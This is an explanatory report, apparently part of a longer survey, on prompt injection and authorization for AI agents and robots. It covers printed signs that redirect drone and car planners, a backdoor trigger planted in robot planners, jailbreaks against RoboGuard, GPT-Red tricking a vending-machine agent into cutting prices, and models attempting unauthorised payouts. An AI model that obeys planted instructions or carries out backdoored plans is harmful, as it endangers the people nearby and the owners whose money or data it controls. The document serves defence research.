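| Choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing | Images from a simulator | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Choosing a car's next action | Street photographs, with the sign added digitally | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| Identifying a police car from a drone | Images from a simulator | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Driving a small robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | Physical, with printed signs | 87.8% | 54.3% |
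| Driving a small robotic car, sign beside its path | Physical, with printed signs | 92.5% | 42.1% |

In the physical tests, another small vehicle blocked the way, so the right command was to stop. With no sign, GPT-4o wrongly commanded the car to go ahead in about 4% of cases and InternVL in 17%. In one case, GPT-4o's command was to move forward even though its explanation included the risk of hitting something. The researchers also ran complete landings in a flight simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered one in 92% of runs when there was one.

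These figures come from tests in which the attacker knew the task and the developer's instructions to the model. Some simpler signs failed. None of the tests used a commercial self-driving car, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tried plain printed notes on planners for a robot arm that sorts fruit and vegetables. They ran 5,670 trials on photographs of a real table, and the arm never moved. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0% of attacks on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Almost every successful attack left a trace in the model's written reasoning, which mentioned the note. The success rate is therefore roughly

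P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, given that it mentions the note)

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767 = 0.27, and for Qwen it is 0.242 × 0.207 = 0.05. Qwen mentioned the notes less often, but the larger difference was that it usually didn't comply when it did mention them.

Covering all text in the photographs before the model processed them stopped every attack. But a robot that fetches medicine needs to read the label, and a car needs to respond to a road worker holding a sign. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication works only where the trusted people are known in advance, as in a household. A road worker may be a stranger with a good reason to give orders. They conclude that on a public street, the robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its physical state, surroundings and mission.

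### A planner with a hidden trigger

A harmless instruction can also produce a harmful plan if the planner itself has been compromised. Developers often adapt a general language model to a robot's job by tuning a small set of extra parameters. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) contaminated that tuning to plant a hidden trigger, so that certain words in a request produced a harmful plan while the planner handled other requests normally.

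In planning tests on seven models, the triggers produced the harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases. These tests only compared the written plans with the steps the attacker wanted, and no robot moved. In a household simulator, the contaminated planners completed ordinary tasks about as often as clean ones, so an owner trying out the robot would have little reason to suspect a problem. A real robot arm also cut at a toy hand instead of a toy apple. This showed that a robot could carry out such a plan, but the paper gives no success rate for it.

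The attacker must contaminate the tuning and then get a trigger word into a request. Contaminating the tuning may be easier than it seems. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says that many robotics companies do not train their own models and may use a third party's (Van Wonderen, *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*, 2026). Checking who sent the request would stop an outsider from using the trigger, but it would not repair the planner. In one test with ten triggers, unrelated words also set off a harmful plan 2.5% of the time, so the owner could set one off by accident.

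Altaweel and colleagues developed a defence in which a second language model judges the plan. They inserted harmful steps into household plans and tested six models as judges. The judges caught between 51% and 96% of the harmful plans when given the whole plan at once. Judging one step at a time, with a running record of where each object was, helped the weaker judges but made some of the better ones raise too many false alarms. The share of Grok-3-mini's alarms that were false rose from 7% to 31%, and it caught no more harmful plans.

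### Checking a plan against the robot's map

RoboGuard, built by Ravichandran and colleagues, also uses a second language model, but that model writes rules and ordinary software enforces them. Together, the model and the software check each plan against the robot's surroundings.

The designer first gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's skills and a few general rules. In the main tests there were three, which were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas. While the robot works, its sensors build a map of regions it can drive to and objects it can reach from them. RoboGuard's language model, the rule writer, applies each general rule to the current map. If the map shows a construction site at region 1, the rule about hazardous areas becomes

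G(!goto(region_1))

G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not", so the robot must never go to region 1 during the plan. This notation is linear temporal logic, which describes what must hold over a sequence of steps. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), which presents an earlier system for language-driven robots, cites work that used a variant of this logic in industrial controllers.

The logic can also express order. The formula G(goto(a) → F(!goto(a))), where F means "eventually", requires a robot that goes to place a to do something else later. RoboGuard instructs its rule writer to use such formulas for rules against blocking a place. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot could block a doorway for an hour and still satisfy the formula.

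RoboGuard then joins all the constraints with "and" and turns them into a small state machine. Suppose the planner proposes to go to the corridor, then to region 1, then back to the dock. The state machine checks the steps in order. Going to the corridor is allowed, but going to region 1 breaks the constraint, and no later step can undo that. RoboGuard rejects the plan and makes the robot satisfy the constraints, aiming to follow the original plan as far as safety allows. A plan to go to the corridor and back would pass unchanged.

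Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an exit, driving into a person and spying on someone. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The attacker is the robot's user, so the request might well pass a check of who sent it.

| Attack | Kind of test | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
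|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Simulation | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Automated jailbreak | Simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Jailbreak by an attacker who can see RoboGuard's workings | Simulation | Not tested | 5.2% |
| Automated jailbreak | Physical robot | 100% | 0% |

The robot still completed all the safe tasks in these tests. The zero in the last row is based on only 35 harmful requests. If the true failure rate were 2.3%, as in the simulation, 35 independent attempts would produce no failures about 44% of the time.

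Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), attacks got past RoboGuard's detection in 82% of cases and led to a hazard in 24%. The gap suggests that RoboGuard's replanning often prevented harm even when it had not detected the violation. Tasks also took 2.8 times as long as without a guard. In the same benchmark, RoboSafe, which checks each low-level action immediately before it runs, could catch dangers that earlier checks had missed, but tasks took 4.5 times as long as without a guard.

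### What has to be right for the check to work

RoboGuard's designers prove that its output always satisfies the constraints, so the remaining risk lies in whatever produces those constraints, starting with the map. In one physical test, the planner was instructed to find a person and drive into them. RoboGuard at first let the robot explore because the map contained no people, and added a constraint once the robot had found someone. If the robot's sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have added the constraint.

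A map can be wrong because of a model's errors or an attack. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes models that invent objects and spatial relations. Another survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), lists attacks that feed false signals to a robot's sensors, including one tested on a real robot. RoboGuard's designers acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause failures and that preventing this needs separate safeguards.

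The general rules also have to cover the danger. A rule against harming people won't protect the medicine in the box unless the rule writer works out that throwing away the box could hurt someone. In tests, RoboGuard sometimes had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of jailbreak tests, unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when it wrote constraints without first reasoning step by step.

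Even complete safety rules would not establish who may command the robot. A forged message could send a delivery robot to a thief's address by a safe route. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) calls this "safety-compliant mission hijacking" and proposes separate gates for safety and authorization. In its small preliminary tests, the authorization gate rejected every unauthorized action.

Finally, the rule writer must be trustworthy. RoboGuard keeps the user's prompt away from it, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner does not reach it directly, but it still receives the map. If the robot's software copied words from a sign into an object's name, a stranger's text could reach the rule writer. The published attacks all came through the user's prompts, so they do not test this route. A hidden trigger in the rule writer would be worse, because the same fault could produce both a harmful plan and constraints that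 allow it.

### Limits on speed, force and area

Some protection can work without interpreting language. Temporal logic suits questions such as whether a robot may enter a room, but Ravichandran and colleagues say it may not suit cases where the physics of motion is critical. For example, a plan to go to the kitchen can be safe at walking pace but dangerous at three times that speed.

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes systems that correct the motion itself. One of them uses control barrier functions to prevent collisions. In a simple version, the controller limits the speed v at which a robot may approach a person to

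v ≤ k × (d − m)

where d is the distance to the person, m is the smallest distance allowed and k sets how sharply the robot slows down. With m at 0.5 metres and k at 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres a second from 2.5 metres away, but at only 0.5 from one metre away. At half a metre it may not come any closer, whatever the planner has ordered.

A limit on force can also keep a gripper from crushing a hand, and a limit on area can keep a drone away from a crowded roof. These limits are most useful when they run on separate hardware or software that the planner cannot change. They still depend on sensors, and they do not account for the purpose of an action. For example, a robot holding a knife can cut a finger with little force, and a slow robot can still block an exit.

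### Should "stop" need authorization?

A robot's gripper may catch the sleeve of a visitor whose voice the robot has never recorded. If the robot does not stop until it has identified the speaker, the check can cause an injury. This is a reason to accept stop commands from unidentified speakers, just as railways let many people send emergency signals. A false stop usually does little harm when the robot is slow and indoors.

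Stopping a machine is not always safe. Burbano and colleagues give the example of a police drone that reads a stranger's sign, reboots and falls to the ground. A robot that stops in an escape route becomes an obstacle, and one of the rules Ravichandran and colleagues tested for disaster work was that the robot must not obstruct first responders.

Designers can make false stops less harmful by choosing what "stop" does in each state. A wheeled robot can brake, then move out of a doorway if the way is clear. A drone can hover or land in a place it has already checked. A gripper may need to open if it is holding a sleeve, but stay closed if it is carrying a pan of hot oil. Cutting the power or rebooting should be a separate command that does need authorization.

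Anyone nearby could then stop the robot, but only an authorised person could restart it. A prankster could still keep interrupting its work, which might make the robot useless in a busy public place. A car in fast traffic is a harder case because it may have no safe place to stop. If a stranger tells it to stop, it should probably slow down and check the road with its own sensors before braking hard.

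## Can a language model tell its owner's instructions from planted ones?

Planted text can open a window or redirect a drone only if a model follows it. Developers therefore try to make models ignore instructions from strangers by training them and by labelling or screening outside text. These defences now work much better in the strongest models than they did a year ago.

### Training a model to rank instructions

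Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions take priority. The developer's instructions rank above the user's, and text from third parties should have no authority. The training examples put these sources in conflict. For instance, a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The model receives a reward for writing the summary and none if it forwards anything. Over many examples, the model becomes less likely to follow the lower-ranked source when sources conflict.

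A model trained on a few kinds of attack may still follow an unfamiliar one, so developers need many varied attacks, and people write them slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model the company built to generate attacks. In each exercise, GPT-Red controls some of the text that another model will process, such as part of a web page or an email. It tries an attack, observes the response and tries again. GPT-Red earns a reward when the attack works, and the defending model earns one for resisting it and completing the original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6.

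The defender must also complete the task, so it cannot earn its reward by ignoring all outside text. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents.

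### Labelling and screening outside text

Developers who cannot retrain a model can change the text it receives. They can put markers around outside text, add a reminder not to follow instructions in it, or repeat the user's request after it. A more thorough method, called spotlighting, alters the outside text throughout to mark it as data.

Another option is a classifier, usually a smaller model, that scores each piece of text for how closely it resembles an attack. Ordinary software then blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

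*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these defences in AgentDojo, a test environment where agents use simulated tools for tasks such as banking and travel. The table gives results for the attack that worked best against undefended agents.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed with no attack | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 45.1% |
| Markers around outside text | 80% | 44.8% |
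| Reminder | 77.5% | 22.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 90% | 17.6% |
| Spotlighting | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Classifier (DeBERTa) | 40% | 3.6% |

Simple markers made almost no difference. Spotlighting stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks, perhaps because the altered text was harder to process. Small differences in the middle column mean little because its figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 tasks. The apparent benefit of repeating the request may come from two of them.

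The classifier was the most disruptive defence, because much legitimate text also contains instructions. If it blocks a customer's email that says "please send the invoice to my new address", the agent cannot do its job. The problem is worse when attacks are rare, because false alarms can then far outnumber real attacks. In an inbox with one planted message among 10,000, a classifier that catches 99% of planted messages and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones would raise about 100 false alarms.

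In these tests, the agent stopped work whenever the classifier detected an attack. With attacks present, it completed only 10 to 25% of its tasks. A stranger could therefore keep such an agent from dealing with the inbox, even without being able to control it.

Ying and colleagues also found that agents running on GPT-4o and GLM-4.7 could often recognise a planted instruction when asked to look for one, but still followed such instructions while working. This is a good reason to make screening a separate step. But a screening model also processes the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to write something that gets past both models.

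### How often do models attempt unauthorised actions?

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises tests of 27 models with simulated tools. The planted text asked for an unauthorised action and presented it as necessary for the user's task. On average, the 12 low-cost models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%.

These attempts took place in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and no real payment or secret left it. In a real product, another check might have stopped the call. The grouping is Mellafe Zuvic's own, based on price and suitability for large volumes of work. It does not show which models companies use, and the averages have no confidence intervals.

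Results varied widely between models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview never attempted the action, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, attempted it in 8.7% of trials. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted it in 98%, so a good result for one of a company's models is weak evidence about its cheaper ones. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted it every time. In a separate simulation of a payment assistant, each of these two tried to make an unauthorised payout in all ten trials.

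Developers also publish results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks succeeded less often, at about 0.05% against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and 0.01% against Astra. The indirect figures matter more for an agent that processes strangers' emails.

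The security company Gray Swan tested both OpenAI models with 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026) report figures for Anthropic's models from Anthropic's system cards.

| Model | Setting | Attacker's budget | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
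| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's indirect attacks | Average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's indirect attacks | Average per query | 0.21% |
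| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan: coding, computer use and other tools | 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan: coding, computer use and other tools | 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5%, with safeguards |

The attacks, settings and budgets differ too much to rank the two companies. Comparisons within one test are more useful, and newer models did better in all of them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Both companies have since released newer models.

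How well a model resists planted instructions depends on the setting as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test but was much more vulnerable when it operated a graphical interface. An owner who saw only the coding result might wrongly conclude that the model can safely operate a browser.

Models within the same family still differ in the newest releases. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the score of a sibling of GPT-6 Astra. If both models took the same test, Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra.

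### Why do fixed tests overstate safety?

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Developers can also train a model to resist the attacks in a well-known test without making it much better at resisting new ones. In October 2025, researchers reported that they had defeated most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

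How secure a model appears in testing can depend heavily on the attacker. OpenAI had human attackers and GPT-Red try to manipulate GPT-5.1 in the same set of scenarios, which had not been part of GPT-Red's training. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. A report based only on the human attempts would have made GPT-5.1 look much safer than it was.

The wording of an attack can make a similar difference. Mellafe Zuvic compared crude planted requests with ones that presented the same action as part of the user's task. The more plausible wording raised the rate of unauthorised attempts from 0 to 57% for Gemma 3 12B, from 3 to 46% for Mistral Large and from 28 to 100% for GLM-4.7. A test with only crude requests would have given Gemma a perfect score. In Spanish, however, the plausible wording lowered the rate for Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, from 24 to 4%.

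A new kind of test can also reveal a weakness that existing ones miss. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where posts encouraged agents to disclose private information or approve improper access, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs, even though it had resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

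Astra's 99.79% also needs some caution because OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach both to train the model and to test it. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside the company, so the 8.5% is a useful second measurement. But they were a fixed set collected earlier in 2026, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. OpenAI has dropped two of its own older prompt-injection tests because recent models scored too close to perfect for the tests to show further progress.

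### What does a small failure rate mean over time?

Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of following a planted instruction each time it encounters one. If the exposures are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of the next, the probability of at least one success in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.005 and n at 200, this is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Only planted instructions count as exposures, not every email or web page. Most people's agents might take a long time to encounter 200 of them, but a determined attacker could send one person that many in a day.

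Results for Claude Opus 4.6 cast doubt on the assumption that attempts are independent. On a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, about 86% of attacks would have succeeded within ten attempts and nearly 100% within 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and attacks almost always failed in others.

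In an extreme case, a model might always follow one of 200 planted texts and never follow the others. The average failure rate would still be 0.5%. An attacker who picked one of these texts at random and sent it 200 times would have a 0.5% chance of success, not the 63% expected if the attempts were independent. An attacker who sent all 200 texts would be certain to succeed, and could then use the one that worked against other agents running the same model. Real attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

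The 63% is therefore probably too high for an agent that repeatedly receives the same spam, and too low for one that a skilled attacker targets.

The expected number of successful attacks is easier to calculate because the exposures don't have to be independent. If the average failure rate over 200 exposures is 0.5%, the expected number is 200 × 0.005 = 1, whether the successes are spread out or all come from one weakness.

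### Is a better model enough for low-stakes actions?

One view is that the best models are already reliable enough to guard against planted instructions when the actions they trigger do little harm. At GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, 200 planted instructions would cause 0.42 unwanted actions on average. If each action turned on a lamp, the owner would hardly notice, and extra checks would probably cause more inconvenience than they prevented. If each action sent a payment of $5,000, the expected loss would be 0.42 × $5,000 = $2,100, so the same model might not be reliable enough to control payments.

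Businesses trust people with routine work even though people make mistakes. OpenAI now compares prompt injection with social engineering, the manipulation of employees by deception, according to *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026). A company can accept that a clerk will occasionally be fooled if the clerk cannot empty its accounts.

Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, however, David C argued that a model cannot be guaranteed to keep instructions separate from data, because it processes both as tokens. Mellafe Zuvic also argues against relying on the model, and found that three agent toolkits did not check the details of each call by default.

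David C's argument is stronger on guarantees, though a lamp hardly needs one. Reducing the failure rate from 3.77% to 0.21% makes successful attacks much rarer, but it does not show which texts will still work.

Relying on the model is harder to justify when one agent controls both a lamp and a bank account, because an attacker can request a payment even if the owner's request was harmless. The model's low failure rate is enough only if separate software prevents the agent from taking high-stakes actions.

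The risk also depends on which model the agent uses. A company that processes thousands of emails a day has a good reason to choose a cheap one, and its customers may not know which it chose. Astra's failure rate is a poor guide to their risk if their emails go to a model like those in Mellafe Zuvic's low-cost group, which attempted the unauthorised action in most trials.

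## What should be checked before a proposed action runs?

Even the best models sometimes propose actions their owners never wanted, so software outside the model has to decide whether each action may run. Many agents already have a simple safeguard called capability gating, which limits the tools they can use. A shop's customer service agent, for example, may be able to look up orders and issue refunds but have no tool for deleting customer records. This works well against a stranger who wants records deleted, but it does nothing against one who wants a refund, because the agent needs the refund tool for its ordinary work.

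Per-call authorization checks the amount, the recipient and any other sensitive arguments every time the agent proposes a refund. A schema can't replace this check, because an attacker's account number also has the right format.

The number of tools that need such checks is growing. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The study also found that a rising share of these tools take actions.

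### What do common toolkits check?

Developers often build agents with a ready-made toolkit that includes the dispatcher. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of three such toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit examined whether each toolkit checks the argument values in a model's tool call against a policy and blocks the call if they violate it.

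LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex all limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none of them checks the argument values against a policy. In LangChain and LangGraph, the dispatcher finds the tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers can attach code that observes each call, but that code isn't guaranteed to be able to stop the call. LlamaIndex also finds the tool by name and passes it whatever arguments the model supplied.

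Stripe's toolkit has two useful limits: a fixed list of permitted actions and a restricted key for the shop's Stripe account. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency, customer and other details as the model wrote them.

These findings apply to developers who rely on the defaults. LangChain and LlamaIndex both let developers add a step for a person to approve a call. The audit covers specific versions of public code, so later versions may differ, and it excludes any checks on Stripe's own servers. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and does not claim that any of the toolkits is vulnerable, since their design leaves these checks to the developer.

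It is reasonable for a toolkit to leave the policy to the developer, because its makers can't know which accounts a shop pays or how large a refund it allows. But they could supply an empty policy that blocks every call to a tool that moves money until the developer fills it in. This would be a nuisance during setup, but a developer who forgot the policy would find out when a payment was refused, before any money was stolen.

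### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and makes its decisions without a language model. It checks each call in a fixed order:

| Stage | The call continues only if |
|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool |
| Permitted values | Every argument that the policy restricts has an approved value |
| Money ceiling | The amount is an ordinary number between zero and the limit |
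| Protection against repeats | The application has supplied an identifier for the operation, where the policy requires one |
| Default deny | The call has passed all the other stages without an error |

The wording of the money rule matters. An early prototype used a simpler comparison, which let through a special value called "not a number". In most programming languages, comparisons with this value come out false, so software that refuses amounts greater than the ceiling will accept it. The current version accepts only a finite number within the range.

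The identifier in the fourth stage lets a payment service detect a duplicate request and avoid paying twice. In the published pseudocode, ScopeGate checks only that the identifier is present, so the protection also depends on the payment service.

In the main example, the policy lists one approved payout account, the bank account that receives a shop's earnings. A model that has read planted text proposes changing the payout account to the attacker's. The call names a real tool and contains a well-formed account number. In a simulated shop, LangChain's ordinary dispatcher carried out the change.

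ScopeGate blocked the same call. The call passed the scope stage because the shop uses that tool, but failed the next stage because the new account was not on the approved list. A spending limit alone would not have caught it, because the call moves no money itself but would send the shop's later earnings to the attacker.

Mellafe Zuvic supplied the harmful call directly, instead of getting a model to produce it, to make this test repeatable. In the payment-assistant simulation, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air produced such calls themselves, and ScopeGate refused every one.

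ScopeGate also refused all 48 unauthorised calls in a fixed set, which included altered names, wrong data types and unusual amounts. In another test, a language model played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal, so it could adjust its next attempt. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. Of the other 11 calls, nine were malformed and two were harmless. In a test for wrongful refusals, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

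These tests are small. A gate that wrongly refused one in five legitimate calls would still have about an 11% chance of allowing all of ten independent ones. In practice, most wrongful refusals would probably come from a policy that left out something the business needed, and only use in a real business would show how often that happens.

A limit on each call does not limit the total. Fifty refunds of $100 would all pass a $200 per-call limit if they went to an approved customer and each had its own identifier. Surapani and colleagues list "aggregation bounds" among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

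### Keeping the policy out of the model's reach

ScopeGate could refuse the payout change because the planted text could not alter the list of approved accounts. If the agent had also had a tool for adding accounts to the list, the attacker could have used it to add an account first, and the payout change would then have passed every stage.

Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that the policy stay fixed during a conversation and that no part of it come from a model's output, even indirectly. The second requirement rules out some arrangements that seem harmless, such as having a model compile a company's list of approved suppliers from last year's emails. One forged invoice among those emails could put a stranger's account on the list before the agent handles any payments.

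A policy like this works without information about why the model proposed a call. ScopeGate would treat a bad call the same way whether it came from a hidden trigger, like those in the robot planners, or from planted text.

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to a protected object is authorized. Capability gating alone does not achieve this, because the developer decides once which tools the agent has, and every later call relies on that decision. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents by requiring identity, permission and policy to be checked together at each tool call.

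Even when a gate checks every access, an agent can still become a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler if the gate's policy allows anything the agent may do for anyone, regardless of whose task it is working on.

### What if nobody can list the right values in advance?

A fixed list of allowed accounts works for a shop with one payout account, but not for open-ended requests. Suppose Ines asks her agent to pay the plumber's bill in her documents folder. The account number is in the bill, and nobody could have listed it when setting up the agent. A gate that allowed only listed accounts would refuse the payment, and allowing any account would remove the protection.

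In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) check proposed actions against permissions that last for a single task. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate language model turns the owner's request into a set of permissions. It receives only the request and vetted descriptions of the tools, so outside text can't influence it at this stage. Each permission names a tool, limits how often the agent may use it, and specifies where each sensitive argument must come from.

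For Ines's request, the permissions might allow one payment, with the account number and amount taken from that bill. Ordinary software then compares each proposed call with the permissions. If an email tells the agent to pay a different account, the software blocks the payment because the account number does not appear in the bill. It also blocks a second payment. But a forged bill in the folder would pass, because the software can check where the number came from but not whether Ines owes the money.

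The permissions may also omit a legitimate step, such as searching another folder for the bill. In that case, a second language model reviews the proposed call and can approve an additional permission for the task. The agent must then propose the call again, and the software checks it as usual.

This breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule, because language models both write the policy and extend it. Letting a model write the initial permissions is easier to justify, since that model has not yet read any outside text. The reviewer is riskier because the proposal it examines can contain values supplied by a stranger.

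Li and colleagues measured how much each part of ToolFence contributed in simulated tasks with planted text and false memories. Attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time against an undefended agent and 5.1% of the time against the full system. Removing only the check on argument values raised the success rate to 24.0%. Limits on tools and on the number of uses therefore helped considerably, but many attacks could succeed by using a permitted tool with the wrong argument. Removing the reviewer hardly changed the attack success rate, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

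Another test used 285 unauthorised proposals. Checking only the tool let 89% of them through. Adding checks on the source of the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to 1.8%, and the full check still accepted all 227 legitimate proposals. The researchers deliberately added many repeated and badly timed calls, so these figures don't show how common each kind of attack is.

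The five proposals that made up the 1.8% all came from one task, in which the owner's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking the source of the number could not help, because it came from the owner.

### Suggestions without permission

An agent may also need to act on outside text in ways that are hard to predict from the request. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, an August 2026 paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to search for the file and use an identifier from the search result to send it. But the result may also contain a request to send a copy to someone else.

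The paper's system, SARA, lets outside text suggest actions but not authorize them. It first derives limits from the user's request, such as which kinds of action the user allows and who may receive the result. As the agent works, a separate language model examines each tool's output without seeing the user's request. If the output includes an instruction to act, SARA records the action and its arguments. Recording an action does not mark the text as malicious, since a website may legitimately instruct a user to enter a code.

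From then on, SARA reviews every call that would change or send something. The action must fit the user's request, any earlier results it relies on must come from permitted calls that succeeded, and each argument needs acceptable support. SARA accepts the report's identifier because the agent found it through a search that served the request, and accepts Alice as a recipient because the user named her. The other recipient appears only in an instruction from outside, so SARA refuses the call.

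An attacker might try to make the address look more legitimate by having it appear again in a later search result. SARA does not count this repetition as support. Without that rule, the attack success rate in the paper's main tests rose from 0.06% to 0.65% in one set of tasks and from 0.17% to 0.75% in another.

The table gives results for ToolFence and SARA in simulated environments. Each pair of figures shows the agent without the defence and then with it.

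| System and agent's model | Test | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | False tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |
| SARA, GPT-4o mini | AgentDojo | 15.8% → 0.06% | 72.5% → 66.7% |
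| SARA, GPT-4o mini | Tasks that depend on new information | 16.1% → 0.17% | 65.0% → 56.0% |
| SARA, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | AgentDojo | 33.3% → 0.62% | 87.7% → 81.2% |
| SARA, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Tasks that depend on new information | 30.9% → 0.63% | 79.0% → 67.1% |

ToolFence and SARA only partly answer the objection about open-ended tasks. ToolFence had little effect on ordinary work, but nearly three in ten attacks still succeeded when the attacker spread instructions over several records. Li and colleagues explain that this can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, so the reviewer may approve it. SARA let through far fewer attacks in its own tests, but on the tasks that depended most on new information, agents using it failed about one in seven of those they could otherwise complete.

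SARA also has a gap that the low figures may not reflect. It starts its full review only after its language model finds text that urges an action. If the model misses a planted instruction, the calls that follow don't get that review. SARA therefore falls short of complete mediation, whereas ToolFence compares every call with its permissions.

Both sets of tests used existing attacks and older models, so they do not show how the systems would perform against an attacker who had studied them. The checks also take time and computing power. In one comparison, ToolFence increased the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. SARA roughly doubled the amount of text that models had to process.

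A business can use different methods for different actions. It could keep a fixed list of payout accounts, which rarely change, and use single-task permissions when the agent searches for files or drafts replies. The reviewer's mistakes would then do less harm, because no approval from a language model could add a payout account.

### Application, gateway or operating system?

A check protects only against actions that pass through it. Mellafe Zuvic describes running ScopeGate inside the application, in a separate program on the same machine, or in a central gateway that handles calls from many agents. The tests ran it inside the application. Mellafe Zuvic argues that all three places give the same protection as long as every call with outside effects goes through the gate, but that condition is easier to meet in some places than in others.

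A check inside the application has the most information, because it can use the owner's request, the tool's name and every argument. But an agent that can run programs on the computer may be able to bypass the payment tool by writing a short program that contacts the payment service directly. A check in the dispatcher would cover only the call that started the program.

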